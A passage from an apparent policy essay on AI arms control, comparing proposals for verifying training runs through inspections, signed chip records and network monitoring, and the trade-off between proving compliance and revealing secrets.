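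Watermarks can identify military systems, but a missing watermark doesn't show that a system is civilian. A state could leave the mark off its best targeting software and run it in an ordinary commercial data centre. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later cheating harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. They also say the cartel can work only if any secret advantage is small and short-lived, no state can gain the power to eliminate its rivals by reaching AGI first, and the rules don't expose companies' important secrets. The cartel therefore works better if AI spreads gradually among rivals than if one of them could win outright.

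### What reveals compliance also reveals secrets

All these proposals need some form of inspection, and states have long disagreed about how much is enough. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, because seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

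*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control agreements are rare partly because an inspection that shows whether a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses for a rival to exploit in a war.

Suppose an agreement is worth 20 to each of two states, but only if inspections catch at least 80 per cent of cheating. Counting chips catches 40 per cent and reveals secrets worth 5. Examining what the chips compute catches 90 per cent and reveals secrets worth 30. The two states won't reach a deal, because counting catches too little cheating and the closer inspection reveals secrets worth more than the agreement. They could reach one if someone found a way to catch 90 per cent while revealing secrets worth only 10.

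Daley applies this to a fairly modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every large training run in advance but could still carry it out. He gives three warnings:

- Access to a data centre can show how fast a country can expand its computing and which sites do national security work.
- AI that spots a forbidden training run can also work out secrets from innocent-looking records, including old records that a rival has stored.
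- Science can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents of a test ban could always point out that a bomb set off in a large cavern produces a weaker signal, even though this would have been difficult to do.

These problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying will allow less access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then demand closer inspections, which increases the fear of spying.

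Daley proposes designing monitoring for "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a determined state. Daley also accepts that a country with a lasting, decisive lead would have no reason to give its rival any warning.

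The trade-off affects the proposals differently. MIRI's inspectors could check the size of a training run without learning much about the model, but they would have to look more closely to see whether the run used a forbidden method. Plan A leaves fewer secrets to protect by making companies publish their research. Publication also gives away much of the American lead, and Forethought worries that China would be in a stronger position if the deal then collapsed. Drexler's inspectors would have to examine weapons, which governments guard closely but which are easier to count than computer programs. The cartel's audits would give inspectors access to military AI itself, where the secrets are probably most valuable.

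### What a chip can prove

Designers hope to ease the trade-off with chips that would record their own work and sign the record with a secret cryptographic key, an approach often called "hardware-enabled guarantees". An inspector could check the signature and learn, for example, that a group of chips had stayed below an agreed number of operations, without seeing the model. The chip could disclose even less by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

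A signed record covers only the chips that produce one. It can't show that a country has no hidden chips, so governments would still need sales records and intelligence agencies. Anyone who extracted the secret key could forge the records. The records also don't show how capable a model is. As algorithms improve, a run far below the agreed limit could produce an equally capable model. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power to reason with, which requires no new training run.

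*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that doesn't require countries to trust each other's chips. Devices attached to a data centre's network would record its traffic. Inspectors would later check the records on computers with no outside connection, and could repeat some of the work to see whether it matched the records. Small, simple computers are easier to protect, so they would handle the steps most critical to security. According to the overview, checking only the total amount of computing, or how much of it went into training, would probably not be enough.

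Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment for Plan A would cost several billion dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Slow detection may be a bigger one, since Daley notes that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model.

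### Preparing before the capability exists

Negotiators may have little time to solve these problems. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that leading AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. A laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. That is a reason to consider controls while companies are still designing a model, before anyone has used it to make a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic faced such a choice when they found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and decided to keep their methods secret.

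Early rules can easily cover the wrong thing, as the Outer Space Treaty did when it banned nuclear weapons "in orbit". An AI treaty written today might limit the size of training runs just as developers find a better way to get the same abilities. According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, AI also lacks most of the visible tests and countable weapons that arms control relied on.

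States can develop ways to inspect AI before they agree on what to limit. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley proposes similar joint tests for AI, in much shorter rounds, to find out what each method can detect, how fast it works and which secrets it reveals. Governments could begin these tests without agreeing on a definition of advanced AI, though they would need one to write limits into a treaty.

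### If the definition is wrong

The table shows what each proposal takes advanced AI to be, and what could go wrong if it turns out to be something else.

| Proposal | Assumed definition | Object controlled | Means of verification | If the definition is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | A superintelligent agent that needs large training runs | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers | If AI remains an obedient tool, the world gives up decades of benefits to avoid a takeover that was never coming. If small runs are enough, the limits miss the danger. |
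| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | AI that could improve itself explosively | The speed of progress, through a shared limit on capability | Chip tracking, audited data centres, published research | If a shortage of computing would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could make one possible. |
| Defensive stability (Drexler) | A broad set of services that people direct | Offensive weapons | Structured transparency | If AI pursues its own goals, it may control the defences. If one state gains a sudden lead, its rivals have no time to pivot. |
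| AI cartel (Vaynman and Volpe) | A general-purpose technology that rivals reach almost together | The difference between military and civilian systems | Watermarks, separate hardware, audits | If the first state to reach AGI can eliminate its rivals, members have a strong reason to cheat. |
| Declared training runs (Daley) | AI whose progress depends on large training runs and gives no lasting monopoly | Surprise | Signed chip records, chip inventories, inspections on request | If a lead is decisive, the leader won't join. If progress comes from better algorithms, a permitted run can still cause a surprise. |
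| Anticipatory arms control (Shaw and colleagues) | Models whose design and release can affect weapons of mass destruction | Laboratories' decisions about models | Not yet settled; joint tests could help to develop it | Early rules may cover the wrong systems and leave the dangerous ones alone. |
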